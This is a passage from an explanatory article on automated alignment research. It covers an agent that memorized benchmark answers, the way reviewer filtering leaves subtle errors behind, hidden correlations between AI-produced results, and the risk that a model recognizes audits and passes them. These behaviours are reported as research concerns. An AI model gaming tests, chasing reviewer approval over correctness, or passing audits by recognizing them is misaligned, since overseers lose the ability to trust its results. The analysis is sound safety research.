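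The researchers then repeated the study with a hidden test set and told both agents about it. They also stopped showing the expected answers and isolated the runs from one another. The memorization disappeared, and Codex did better than Claude on the hidden test's main measures. Codex's low score in the original study had therefore hidden both a good general method and memorized answers. Because Askarbekuly and colleagues made all four changes at once, they can't tell which one stopped the memorization.

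Neither study involved an alignment metric. In both, people could recognize the problem by inspecting the agent's output, because they knew what a useful group of books or a general program looks like. Failure is harder to recognize when the goal is honesty.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis and colleagues at AISI argue that this difficulty could undermine automated alignment research even if the agents have no wish to sabotage it. People can't safely test a powerful AI system by giving it the chance to cause serious harm, so they have to use proxies such as honesty tests and judge what the results imply about its behaviour in real use. They can't check that judgement directly, and they may make systematic mistakes in it.

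If agents learn from human approval, the errors that remain will tend to be those that people don't notice. Filtering by reviewers can produce this effect even without learning. Suppose 100 research results contain errors, 90 of them obvious and ten subtle, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. Nine of each kind remain, so the subtle share rises from 10% to 50%. Agents that learn from the rejections will also make fewer obvious errors, which raises the subtle share further.

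Combining many results doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If ten independent tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if the tests share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and all of them would miss the model if it were false, the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect results produced by AI agents to have more of these hidden connections, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model.

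In the August study, Chen and colleagues argue that the research they automated is comparatively safe to hand over because benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works, which reduces the role of human judgement. But people still have to judge the benchmarks. The researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark, and a sample of 25 would miss a flaw affecting 2% of examples about 60% of the time.

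The paper's claims have also narrowed. An earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, contrasted an "objective benchmark" with a fallible human judge. The later version drops the phrase "objective benchmark", removes "Reliably" from the title and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

In the study, highly capable agents optimized fixed alignment benchmarks over about 150 attempts per failure, and the resulting models also behaved better on tests the agents had not optimized. This answers part of the sceptics' case by showing that a strong optimizer doesn't always make a fixed alignment metric useless, at least when several benchmarks measure a familiar failure and separate checks catch the obvious exploits.

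But in the main experiments, the capable AI systems were the researchers, and the models they trained were small. The results don't show what would happen if the trained model could recognize an audit and had a reason to pass it. The experiments also didn't test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which matters because the November 2025 study found that training on coding tasks could produce new misbehaviour.

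Benchmarks can also miss rare failures. A typical benchmark in the study has about 200 test examples, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 uses would have an 82% chance of not appearing. Some failures may emerge only over days of work, which makes each measurement slow and expensive. The agents have no benchmark to optimize when nobody has identified the failure yet.

The hidden benchmarks and Petri are also proxies, so the study can't settle whether the remaining errors are ones that reviewers would miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying this with tasks that experts can mark reliably but other people can't. Researchers could let agents optimize for the approval of non-experts, then have experts count the errors the non-experts missed. If that number rose as approval rose, it would support their prediction. The experiment would still require someone who knows the right answer, and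 there may be no such person when the system under review is more capable than any expert.
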